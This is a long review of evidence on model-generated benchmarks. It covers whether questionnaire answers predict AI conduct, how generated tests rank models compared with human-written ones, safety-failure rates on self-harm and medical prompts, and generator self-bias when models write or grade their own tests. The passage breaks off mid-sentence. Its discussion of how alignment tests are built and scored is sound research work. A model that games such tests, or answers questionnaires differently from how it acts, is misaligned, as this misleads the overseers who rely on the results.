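The new questions gave a wider range than the originals on most traits, but sometimes a narrower one. Questions about self-awareness did badly because the "unaware" answer was often something a human would say, such as that they love spicy food, and the model didn't choose it even when told to. The range also depends on how the instruction is written. Better-tuned instructions raised the upper limit by as much as 35 points on some sets, so a narrow range can result from a poor instruction rather than poor questions.

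### Questionnaires and conduct

All of these comparisons are between questionnaires, so the human-written and model-written versions could agree exactly and both be wrong about how a model would act. A model that picks "human input is crucial" hasn't submitted to human review, and had no code to check and no way to avoid a reviewer. A model working as an agent receives different inputs, chooses among many possible actions and sees their consequences. Using its questionnaire answers to predict its behavior assumes that it can predict what it would do and will report this accurately.

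Even so, researchers continue to use the two-option format, with better models writing the questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write questions from documents about AI risk, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Some of the questions were only loosely connected to the passage meant to inspire them.

### Comparisons on newer models

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are several generations old, and the main generator in the comparison dates from 2022, so the gaps of 14 and 23 points may not hold for current models. Very few studies have repeated the comparison, and none has the 2022 collection's matched traits.

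In the closest study, *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four unnamed mainstream models three sets of prompts about medical advice and self-harm. The human-written prompts came from published datasets. A model wrote a "generic" set from ordinary instructions. For the NodeSyn set, a specially trained model broke each subject into three levels of topics. Another model then searched the web for documents on these topics and noted which countries and social groups they mentioned. A generator turned combinations of these topics, countries and groups into prompts.

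A medical reply counted as a failure if it answered without any disclaimer, and a self-harm reply if the judge found it harmful or risky. The failure rates were:

| Subject | Model | Human-written | Generic model-written | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| | B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| | C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| | D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |
| Self-harm | A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
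| | B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| | C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
| | D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

Models wrote both the easiest and the hardest prompts. On medical advice, the failure rate averaged 6.5% on the generic set, 23.6% on the human-written set and 29.8% on NodeSyn. The method a model used to write the prompts affected failure rates more than whether a model wrote them.

The order of the models also changed. On medical advice, Model B did worst on the human-written prompts and tied for best on the generic ones. On self-harm, the human-written and NodeSyn prompts put all four models in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

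Rashid and colleagues emphasise that NodeSyn produced up to five times as many failures as human-written prompts. That figure comes from testing Model C on self-harm, the most favourable of eight comparisons. For Model B on medical advice, the two failure rates differ by half a point.

More importantly, the researchers wanted prompts that expose failures and did not try to match topics. The human-written self-harm prompts come from work on detecting suicidal thoughts in social-media forums, while some of NodeSyn's are written from the viewpoint of researchers or healthcare professionals. A model might reasonably treat these differently. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of author and topic, as the 2022 collection does, but has no version that tries to separate them.

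The result also depends on the judge. Reviewers found errors in 60 of 700 sampled cases, so differences of a point or two between sources mean little. On the self-harm prompts, the main judge found fewer failures in replies to generic prompts than in replies to human-written ones. When the researchers ran separate safety classifiers on the same replies, one showed the reverse, flagging 4.2% of replies to generic prompts and 2.1% of replies to human-written ones.

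Moral dilemmas provide even less evidence. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas from the model-generated collection DailyDilemmas and from Reddit posts that a model had rephrased. But it used DailyDilemmas only for dilemmas about harm, fairness and loyalty to a group, and needed the Reddit posts to cover the rest of morality. A difference in results between the two sources could therefore be due to their different moral subjects.

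### Human ratings of generated scenarios

Most makers of new alignment tests don't write a human version for comparison. Generating tests has become very quick. Anthropic used its tool Bloom to build tests of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models. Testers who want to check generated scenarios usually ask people to rate them.

*Pressure Reveals Character* has one of the more thorough checks. Its 904 scenarios come from Bloom, from an automated auditing tool and from people, and a person reviewed every machine-generated scenario before it was included. Five raters then scored each of 100 scenarios from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.35 for clarity, 4.17 for how well the scenario fit the behaviour it was meant to test, and 3.86 for plausibility. Plausibility was lowest partly because some scenarios are deliberate attacks that ordinary users would seldom make.

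The ratings are good, but they cover only the scenarios that survived review, and they combine all three sources. Raters also can't tell whether a scenario shifts one model's score more than another's. Early Claude's questions passed a crowdworker check on relevance and labels, but Haiku still answered them very differently from the human-written ones.

Raters may also disagree with each other. For *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test of how models respond to indirect signs of self-harm, its authors reviewed prompts they had constructed for different cultural contexts. Their average quality ratings were high, but their agreement with each other was limited, and they don't treat the review as proof that the prompts are culturally authentic.

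A better check would take little work in some cases. *Pressure Reveals Character* records the origin of each scenario, and its benchmark is public. Anyone with the scores could rank its 24 models separately on the hand-written and the generated scenarios and compare the two rankings, ideally within each behaviour so that differences in topic don't affect the comparison.

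## Do model-generated benchmarks rank models as human-written ones do?

Model-generated benchmarks usually separate strong models from weak ones much as human-written benchmarks do, but they order models of similar ability less reliably. Most of the evidence comes from ability tests, which allow a better-controlled comparison than trait questionnaires. People can check the answer to a question about a passage, but nobody knows how power-seeking a model really is. Researchers can also give a generator the same instructions that crowdworkers followed, so the two sets of questions are less likely to differ in subject. However, these results apply to alignment tests only by analogy.

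### Remaking two reading tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović used GPT-4-Turbo to produce new versions of two human-written reading tests, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA tests whether a reader can work out what follows from a negated statement. In one passage, adult manatees have no incisors, canines or premolars. A crowdworker asked whether an unknown skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee, while GPT-4-Turbo generated a question about whether a canine tooth could belong to one. DROP questions, such as how many more yards the last touchdown covered than the first, require counting, comparison or arithmetic.

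Both tests also contain edits, which are small changes to a passage or question. CondaQA has three edits of each passage: one rewords the negated statement, one changes what it negates, and one removes the negation. A model gets credit for a "bundle" only if it answers the question correctly for the original passage and all three edited ones.

The instructions written for crowdworkers worked poorly as prompts. On CondaQA, at most four of 16 trial questions followed them. Gill and colleagues then had the model work in steps, finding what the passage negates, reversing it, considering what would follow, and then writing a question. The model wrote eight questions per passage, and the researchers used further model calls to discard those that missed the negation, tested a plain fact or restated the negated sentence.

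One of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions in the final samples to be valid. For edits, the share ranged from 98.2% for removing a negation to 65.0% for adding a reasoning step to a DROP question. The winning DROP prompt had produced 16 valid questions out of 16 in its trial, so a small trial can overstate how often a prompt produces valid questions.

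Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared human-written and generated items on how well they met the guidelines. They preferred the generated version more often in five of six categories, but the margins were small. On CondaQA, with 31 pairs per category, they preferred the generated version 10 to 6 for rewordings, 12 to 11 for changes to what is negated, and 11 to 10 for questions. They preferred the human version 11 to 6 for the extra reasoning steps in DROP. Excluding pairs with an invalid generated item makes the margins look much larger, but this favors the generated items because the invalid human items stay in.

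To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only valid generated items on which at least two of three crowdworkers gave the same answer. They tested five models on both versions. The DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer:

| Model | CondaQA questions, human | CondaQA questions, generated | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
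|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The five models kept the same order on DROP, but not on CondaQA. On CondaQA questions, GPT-4o went from last to first, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was -0.30. On bundles, Llama 3.3 went from first to last, and the correlation was -0.36. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions but gained only 3 points on them, so an advantage for the generator doesn't obviously explain the changes in ranking.

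Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. The CondaQA results alone are too limited to support this conclusion. The generated version has 59 questions and 44 bundles, and the best model answered only about five more questions correctly than the worst. GPT-4o gained 13.9 points more than Llama 3.3 between the two versions, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points if the human-written set is a similar size.

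An appendix weakens the case further. In the main test, each model answered for all four passages of a bundle in one chat. When each passage got its own chat, Llama 3.3 scored 27.9% on the human-written bundles and 27.3% on the generated ones, and its collapse disappeared. o3-mini led on both versions, and the rank correlation for bundles rose from -0.36 to 0.62. So changing the chat format affected the ranking about as much as changing the author appeared to. On single questions, all five models scored within 3.4 points of each other on the generated version, a gap of two questions.

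The difference in difficulty is better supported, although the DROP figure is probably too large. GPT-4o scored 84.8 on the generated version and 61.7 on the human-written sample, but it scored 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test. The human-written sample contained only questions for which people had also written a harder variant, and these seem to have been unusually difficult. Most of the 23-point gap therefore comes from the choice of human-written questions.

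### Generating questions from documents

A generator can write questions that are hard for other models by using information those models don't have. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, let the generator read a text, list its topics and write a question about each one, with an answer and a justification. The models being tested then answered without seeing the text, whereas those in Gill's tests were given the passage.

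Majurski and Matuszek used questions from 12 existing datasets as the human standard. Many made no sense without their accompanying passages. One, for example, asked what day "the game" was played. Llama-4-Maverick rewrote this question to name Super Bowl 50 and its stadium, and added three wrong dates as answer choices. The human standard is therefore partly model-written, which may have raised its agreement with the model-generated benchmarks. The results changed little when two other models did the rewriting.

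They ranked 13 models on both kinds of question. With Llama-4-Maverick as the generator, the rank correlation on multiple-choice questions was 0.923. With gpt-4.1-mini it was 0.742 (the paper also gives 0.753). These are the results for nine of the 13 generators:

| Generator | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
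| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| gemma-3-4b | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The questions gpt-4.1-mini wrote were so easy that almost every model scored near 100%, which left little difference to rank the models by. Majurski and Matuszek attribute this to the amount of detail in the questions. One question asks how the overuse of antibiotics, particularly in livestock, contributes to bacterial resistance. Two of the three wrong options deny that it does, so a reader can reject them from the question alone. Gill's generated CondaQA questions were also easier than the human-written ones, but they were shorter, averaging 18 words against 27, so length alone isn't the cause.

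The correlation was lower on open-ended questions than on multiple choice for 10 of the 13 generators, although the researchers say their findings hold for both formats. A mixture of questions from five generators had a correlation of 0.91 on multiple choice but only 0.61 on open-ended questions. On a subset of six datasets, the same mixture reached 0.92 on open-ended questions, so the correlation also depends heavily on the choice of datasets.

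A harder trial used textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, and the rank correlation was 0.83. The researchers checked 120 of these questions by hand and found nine (7.5%) faulty. That error rate can easily exceed the gap between two leading models' scores. Majurski and Matuszek consider the method unsuitable for testing the most capable models.

*YourBench* (2025) has the most impressive headline figure. It recreated seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each, and models' average scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 1.00 with those on the originals (the paper mentions eight models but seven data points). Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation was only 0.30. This pooled correlation could be low even if the models kept their order within every subject, for example if the new astronomy questions were much harder than the old ones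 and the new anatomy questions were not. But a tester interested in one subject still can't rely on the perfect correlation of the averages.

The *YourBench* questions, unlike those of Gill and colleagues, were harder than the originals. Some of that difficulty may come from flawed questions, since human reviewers accepted only about 85% of those that *YourBench* generated from another set of documents.

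### Search settings and language models

Whether model-generated and human-written benchmarks agree depends on what is being compared. The clearest evidence comes from systems that search a collection of documents and then have a language model write an answer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) used about 100 human-written questions and 100 generated by GPT-4o for each of four collections, two public and two from a software company.

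The first experiment compared four systems that used the same language model but different search settings. One retrieved a single chunk of text, another up to five, and a third up to ten, while the fourth always retrieved ten, however poor the match. The human-written and generated questions produced similar rankings of the systems. With BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, the average Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.84, or roughly one reversed pair for every two collections. Two other measures averaged 0.67, or one reversed pair per collection.

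The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and varied the language model. The rankings of up to five models differed substantially, and several correlations were low or negative. These results come without a statistical test, and a single correlation means little with so few models. Still, the contrast with the first experiment recurred across collections and measures.

The search settings differed mainly in how much text they supplied, and more text generally helped on both kinds of question. Language models differ in many ways, including how long and how literal their answers are. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's reference answers favoured models with a similar style. That can't fully explain the result, because the rankings also differed on measures that use no reference answer.

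The questions also differed in how specific they were. One human question asks how many state parks there are in Virginia, and the answer depends on the year. A generated question from the same collection asks which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. Vague questions leave more room for models to give different answers, so they can reveal differences between models that narrow questions don't.

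Even in the first experiment, generated and human-written questions produced nearly unrelated rankings on one measure, which scored whether the search put the most relevant text first. The average correlation was 0.08. Every system scored highly on the generated questions because the top-ranked chunk usually contained the answer, but on most human-written question sets, the system that retrieved one chunk did clearly worse.

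Natural and synthetic test items that give similar results on one measure may still differ on another. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on natural and synthetic cases of conflicting documents. The models recognised the conflict at similar rates, 36.0% on the natural cases and 32.2% on the synthetic ones, but their average score for keeping to the documents fell from 0.83 to 0.68. There were only 27 natural cases, so the similar recognition rates are weak evidence that the two sources are equivalent.

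### Documents written to a specification

In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) tested Majurski and Matuszek's claim on a different kind of item. Language models wrote 62,899 documents, each to a specification that fixed its subject, genre, audience and other features. Bommarito evaluated 24 embedding models by having a simple classifier use their embeddings of the text to recover those features.

For the subject task, Bommarito compared the ranking on these documents with rankings on two human-written collections: passages from old books in Project Gutenberg and catalogue records from LCSHBench.

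| Comparison | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *SHELF* and Gutenberg | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| *SHELF* and LCSHBench | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Gutenberg and LCSHBench | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

The last row shows how closely two human-written sources agree with each other. The model-written documents agree a little less with either source, although the intervals overlap and the difference could be chance. Bommarito also tried three other subject-based tasks, with the criterion for agreement set in advance, and all three met it.

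Absolute scores did not carry over. A simple word-frequency classifier, trained separately on each benchmark, scored 0.88 on *SHELF* but only 0.51 on Gutenberg and 0.56 on LCSHBench. This is partly because the generated documents often include the name of their subject, which appears in the first 200 words of 19.1% of them, against 6.1% of the Gutenberg passages. Deleting these names lowered the average *SHELF* score by 3.4 points but barely changed the order of the models (a correlation of 0.987). A shift like this, shared by all the models, can make a test far too easy without harming its ranking of them.

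### Why some rankings agree

A stronger generator helps only up to a point. The smallest generators in Majurski and Matuszek's study did badly, but Llama-3.1-8B produced a better ranking than gpt-4.1, a much more capable model. A model that can write correct questions can't necessarily write ones that separate the models being tested. Gill and colleagues suggest that their step-by-step prompts may have made questions simpler as well as more valid.

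Grounding questions in documents isn't enough either. It gives the generator facts to work from and makes answers easier to check, but all the generated questions above came from documents, including those on which the rankings differed. The generator also still has to choose what to ask about a document, and it may pick details that real users would rarely need.

Easy questions harm rankings more directly, through a ceiling effect. If two models get 69% and 79% of questions right, the better model leads on a 100-question test about 94% of the time. If every question becomes easier by the same amount on the difficulty scale that Recht and colleagues used for ImageNet, so that the scores rise to 97.7% and 98.9%, the difference in skill is unchanged, but the better model leads only about 75% of the time, counting a tie as half. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) includes pairs of models that both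 got at least 171 of 180 questions right and differed by one answer, so a single faulty item could reverse their order.

### Wide ranges and close races

A rank correlation gives no special weight to the top-ranked models. Suppose two tests rank 13 models, the number in Majurski and Matuszek's study, and the rankings match except that the top four are in reverse order. The squared rank differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 20/2,184, or 0.945. That is higher than the 0.923 for their best generator, although every pair among the top four is reversed.

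*SHELF* contains a real example. Its 24 models had a rank correlation of 0.815 between identifying a document's subject and identifying its genre. Splitting Bommarito's published scores by rank on the subject task gives very different figures:

| Models, by rank on the subject task | Spread of subject scores | Rank correlation with genre |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.217 | 0.82 |
| Bottom 12 | 0.163 | 0.90 |
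| Top 12 | 0.050 | 0.44 |
| Top 8 | 0.040 | 0.19 |

Both tasks use the same documents, so a change of author did not cause the reordering. The top models score close together, and small differences between the tasks are enough to reorder them. Changing the source has the same effect to a lesser degree. Leaving out the three weakest models lowered the correlation between *SHELF* and LCSHBench from 0.765 to 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93.

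Two tests would disagree somewhat about how models rank even if their items came from the same source. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, derives the expected Kendall correlation between two such tests. If p is the chance that a test puts a given pair of models in the right order, the tests agree about that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The difference is (2p − 1)², and the expected correlation is its average over all pairs. If the true gap between two models equals one standard error of the measured gap, p is 0.84 and the pair contributes only 0.47. If the gap is three standard errors, the pair contributes 0.99. Adding much weaker models to a study therefore raises the correlation without making the test better at distinguishing the best models. As the tests get longer, the remaining disagreement depends on the closest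 pair of models.

*RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company. Its ranking of 12 models correlates at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, and the same five models lead both. But the Sonnet model ranks second on the benchmark and fifth on the real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place have almost the same score.

A high correlation can also hide one large exception. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) measured how well models graded 48 human-labelled and 48 synthetic mathematical proofs, and the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 across models. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking did significantly worse on the synthetic proofs, while most of the other models did about as well or better on them.

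## Does a model score higher on a test it generated?

A model usually scores higher on a test it generated if it also wrote the answer key or graded the answers. When people or software decide which answers are right, most studies find little or no advantage on average, although a few models still do far better on their own family's items. Generator self-bias is the part of such an advantage that comes from having written the test rather than from being a better model.

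### Measuring the advantage

Raw accuracy can't show self-bias. A model that scores 66% on human-written questions and 60% on its own may have written questions that are harder for everybody. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a group of reference models that take the same test:

relative performance = model's accuracy / mean accuracy of the reference models

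self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 66% on the human-written test, where the reference models average 60%. Its relative performance is 66/60, or 1.10. If the model scores 60% on the test it generated, where the reference models average 50%, its relative performance there is 1.20. Its self-bias is therefore 1.20 − 1.10 = 0.10, even though its accuracy is six points lower on its own test.

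Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, generate tests and take each other's. They used MATH as the human standard for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. For a group that averages 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points.

Some models had probably seen the human-written questions in training. Two of the seven models showed signs of contamination on MATH, and four did on MMLU-Pro. This makes the self-bias of those models look too small and that of the others too large. The averages across all seven should be unaffected, however, because the generators were also the reference models, so their relative performances on any one test average exactly 1. The human test therefore has no effect on the average self-bias, and 0.103 means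 that the models' relative performance on their own tests averaged 1.103.

### Wording, topic and wrong labels

To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues built tests in which the model supplied only the wording, the topics or the labels. To test wording, they had the model rephrase human-written questions and kept the human answer key. To test topic, they kept the model's own questions but had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rephrase and answer them in place of people, because paying people to do this for every model was impractical. To test labels, they had the model write the answer key for human-written questions.

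| Part taken from the model | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topic | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Yuan and colleagues estimate that wrong labels contributed 67% of the self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are shares of the sum of three parts, which is larger than the self-bias measured on the whole test (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so the parts must overlap. The order of the causes is therefore clearer than their exact shares. In mathematics, wrong labels contributed almost four times as much as the topic.

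The topic figures are less certain than the finding about answer keys because they depend on o3-mini, which may share mistakes with the two other OpenAI models in the group. The other two experiments didn't need o3-mini because they could use questions and answers that people had already written.

A wrong answer key favors the model that wrote it because models repeat their mistakes. If model i gives answer y with probability pᵢ(y), it matches a label it wrote itself with probability Σ pᵢ(y)², and a label that model j wrote with probability Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). Yuan and colleagues prove that, averaged over models, self-written labels produce at least as many matches as labels written by other models, because the difference between the two averages is a sum of squares, (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))², which can't be negative.

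For example, suppose model A answers "7" 90% of the time and "8" 10% of the time, while model B gives each answer half the time. A matches its own labels 82% of the time and B matches its own 50% of the time, an average of 66%. Each matches the other's labels 50% of the time. These rates are the same whatever the correct answer is.

### A remedy with several generators

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called Silencer, has four steps:

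1. **Shared attributes.** Each generator lists topics and other features that questions could have, such as the number of reasoning steps. Each then merges everybody's lists and writes questions from the result.
2. **Cross-paraphrase.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. **Label calibration.** All the generators answer the question. Its author reads their answers and reasoning, then keeps or changes the label.
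4. **Weighted pooling.** The final test takes more questions from generators whose tests agree with the rest.

All the generated tests start with equal weight. The method computes each model's weighted average performance across the tests, then correlates the models' results on each test with these averages. Each test's correlation determines its new weight, and the process repeats until the weights settle. The pool of generated tests takes the place of a human-written one.

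Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 over three kinds of task and two ways of generating questions. The average Pearson correlation with human benchmarks, which compares scores and not just ranks, rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens.

The results for mathematics show which steps did the work:

| Steps used | Self-bias | Correlation with human benchmark |
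|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared attributes | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Cross-paraphrase | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Label calibration | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| These three together | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| These three, with equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| These three, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Pooling reduced self-bias largely by dilution, since a model that wrote a third of a test has its advantage on only a third of the questions. Dividing the single-generator self-bias of 0.100 by three predicts 0.033, and equal pooling of three generators left 0.031. With seven generators, dilution predicts 0.014 and the measured value was 0.008. Weighting lowered these values only to 0.030 and 0.005, so a tester gets most of the benefit by simply pooling several generators. Pooling can't remove a mistake that all the generators share, and weighting might even favour that mistake because it rewards agreement.

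Label calibration alone cut self-bias in mathematics by only 8%, but wrong labels could still be the main cause, because most of them survived calibration. Label accuracy, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The model that wrote each label also made the final decision on whether to change it.

### When the generator also grades

Many tasks have no single right answer, so a judge has to score the replies. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied what happens in translation when one model writes the test and also judges it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction. All three models translated every text, and the researchers turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best:

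self-bias = model's average rank on its own benchmark − mean of its average ranks on the other models' benchmarks

A negative value means that a model ranks better on its own benchmark than on the others'. These are the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
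| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 each come first on their own benchmark. Claude's self-bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2, or −0.550. It is fairer to compare two models on the third model's benchmark. Compared this way, Gemini beats both of the others and GPT-4.1 beats Claude, yet Claude wins on its own benchmark by the widest margin of the three.

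Xu and colleagues also separated the two roles. They isolated writing by scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, an automatic metric independent of the three models, and isolated grading by having the models judge translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | -0.124 | -0.239 | -0.093 |
| Grades the translations | -0.302 | -0.443 | -0.303 |
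| Does both | -0.261 | -0.294 | -0.550 |

They conclude that the two biases compound. All three models did show significantly more self-bias when they did both the writing and the grading than when they did only the writing. But only Claude showed more self-bias doing both than in either role alone. Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed the most when grading human-written texts. The grading experiment used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that grading is the larger problem and that the biases don't always compound.

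### Peers as the standard

The formula uses the other two models' benchmarks as the truth instead of a human ranking, and those benchmarks favour their own makers. Suppose three equally good models never tie, and each model's benchmark ranks its maker first and the other two second and third equally often. A fair average rank would be 2. Each model averages 1 on its own benchmark and 2.5 on its peers' benchmarks, so the formula gives -1.5, although the model's own benchmark improved its rank by only 1. The remaining 0.5 comes from the peers' bias towards themselves. Xu and colleagues accept that they measure relative self-preference and not distance from the truth.

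Ties also distort the figures. Without ties, the three ranks on each benchmark would add up to 6, but the columns above add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, so tied translations evidently share the better rank. More ties on a benchmark therefore improve every model's average rank. Subtracting this shared change moves GPT-4.1's self-bias from -0.29 to -0.40 and Claude's from -0.55 to -0.44, and barely changes Gemini's. All three models still show self-bias, but Claude's stands out less, which weakens the strongest evidence for compounding.

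### Why rarer languages make it worse

Self-bias was lower when the models wrote in English. It ranged from -0.62 to -0.16 for translation from Bemba or Aymara into English, and stayed within 0.15 of zero in the opposite direction.

Bemba and Aymara are low-resource languages, with little text available for training. The models wrote varied English, but in these languages each kept repeating a small set of its own phrases. At least ten repeated four-word sequences appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones ended with the same word over and over. Gemini translated that string as "various other activities", which reads like a normal ending. When the models translated Gemini's repetitive Bemba texts, Gemini kept the repetition in 81% of its translations, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for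 Claude.

The generator may also avoid texts that it can't translate. When Gemini had to supply a reference translation with each Bemba text, its average error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. But all three models still showed self-bias on Bemba when they wrote the texts without reference translations, so this avoidance isn't the whole cause.

A filtering experiment supports the idea that repetitive writing contributes to self-bias. From each model's 200 texts, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 most similar to its other texts and the 50 least similar, then scored both sets with the independent metric. Self-bias was about a third weaker on the varied set than on the repetitive one for Gemini (-0.170 versus -0.240) and GPT-4.1 (-0.195 versus -0.296), and it disappeared for Claude (0.045 versus -0.205).

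Self-bias is harder to measure in translation from common languages because the models do so well. For Chinese to English, all three models scored at least 5.998 out of 6 on Gemini's benchmark, too close to the maximum for bias to show. Xu and colleagues therefore also had the models write and grade chatbot prompts. They describe self-bias on English prompts as near zero, but GPT-4.1's was -0.205, about the same as its -0.218 on Bemba prompts. Ties account for most of both values. With the correction above, self-bias in English is between -0.06 and -0.10 for all three models. In Bemba it is -0.39 for Gemini, -0.31 for Claude and only -0.09 for GPT-4.1.

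This matters because testers are most likely to need generated tests in languages with few human-written ones. Self-bias is less of a worry when the generator isn't among the models the tester wants to compare. All three models ranked the open models Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen 3 in the same order on Bemba.

Regenerating a benchmark with a different model can show whether the choice of generator affects other models' rankings as well as the generator's own. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests how well models judge conversations, regenerated its conversations with Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5 and compared the rankings of 21 judges. The model that generated the conversations gained an advantage, but the other judges' ranks changed little, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

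### Does an outside check remove the advantage?

If wrong labels are the main cause, self-bias should shrink when something other than the generator decides which answers are right. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. Its questions are about whether a software version meets a stated condition. For example, version 1.0.5 doesn't satisfy ">1" in Cargo, the package manager for the programming language Rust, because ">1" there means 2.0.0 or later.

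Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed 60 questions each, and another 60 came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers, used two independent programs to label every question, and kept only the questions on which the programs agreed. All six target models correctly answered only about 60% of the questions on Cargo's ">1" rule, so if one of them had written the answer key, it could have earned credit for its own misreading.

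When answers were scored with the outside key, no model had a statistically significant advantage on its own questions, and Gemini did significantly worse on its own. GPT-4.1 did ten points better on the questions from its own source, but with only 60 of them, chance could explain the difference. The comparison could also have missed a real advantage of several points.

People did the checking in Hasegawa, Imrattanatrai and colleagues' *ProMQA* (2024), a set of questions about cooking videos. One question might ask whether the cook has missed a step. A model generated questions and answers from written descriptions of the video, people verified them, and the models under test then watched frames from the video itself. In a side experiment, a person also graded the replies:

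| Model tested | GPT-4o's questions | Gemini 1.5 Pro's questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.0 | 12.7 |

GPT-4o and Gemini each scored lower on their own questions than on the other's. GPT-4o led Gemini by 9 points on its own questions and by 24 on Gemini's, whereas self-bias would produce a larger lead on its own. But the percentages imply fewer than 60 questions from each generator, and the 15-point difference between these leads has a standard error of about 11 points, so the result rules out a large self-bias but not a small one. The models also worked from text when writing questions and from images when answering them, which may have reduced any advantage from familiarity with their own writing.

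Two larger comparisons had similar results. *DevBench* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 generate 684 programming items each, scored them pass or fail, and found no systematic advantage for models from the generator's family. The three sets of items ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.91. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tested whether models can spot anomalies in text and found a family advantage close to zero for four generator families. It also reports that no family came first on its own test, but this is weak evidence because a family can gain several points without coming first.

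### Large exceptions under automatic scoring

The average can hide large differences. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require outside tools such as databases and web services. To make each task, one model pursued a goal on the live services, and a model from a different family turned the record into a list of effects that a solution must produce. Software, rather than a model, then checked whether each tested model produced those effects in all three of its attempts.

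Seventeen of the 24 targets came from families that had written some of the tasks. On average, they did 0.5 points better on their own family's tasks than on the rest, and the median difference was -0.2. Four models were far from that average:

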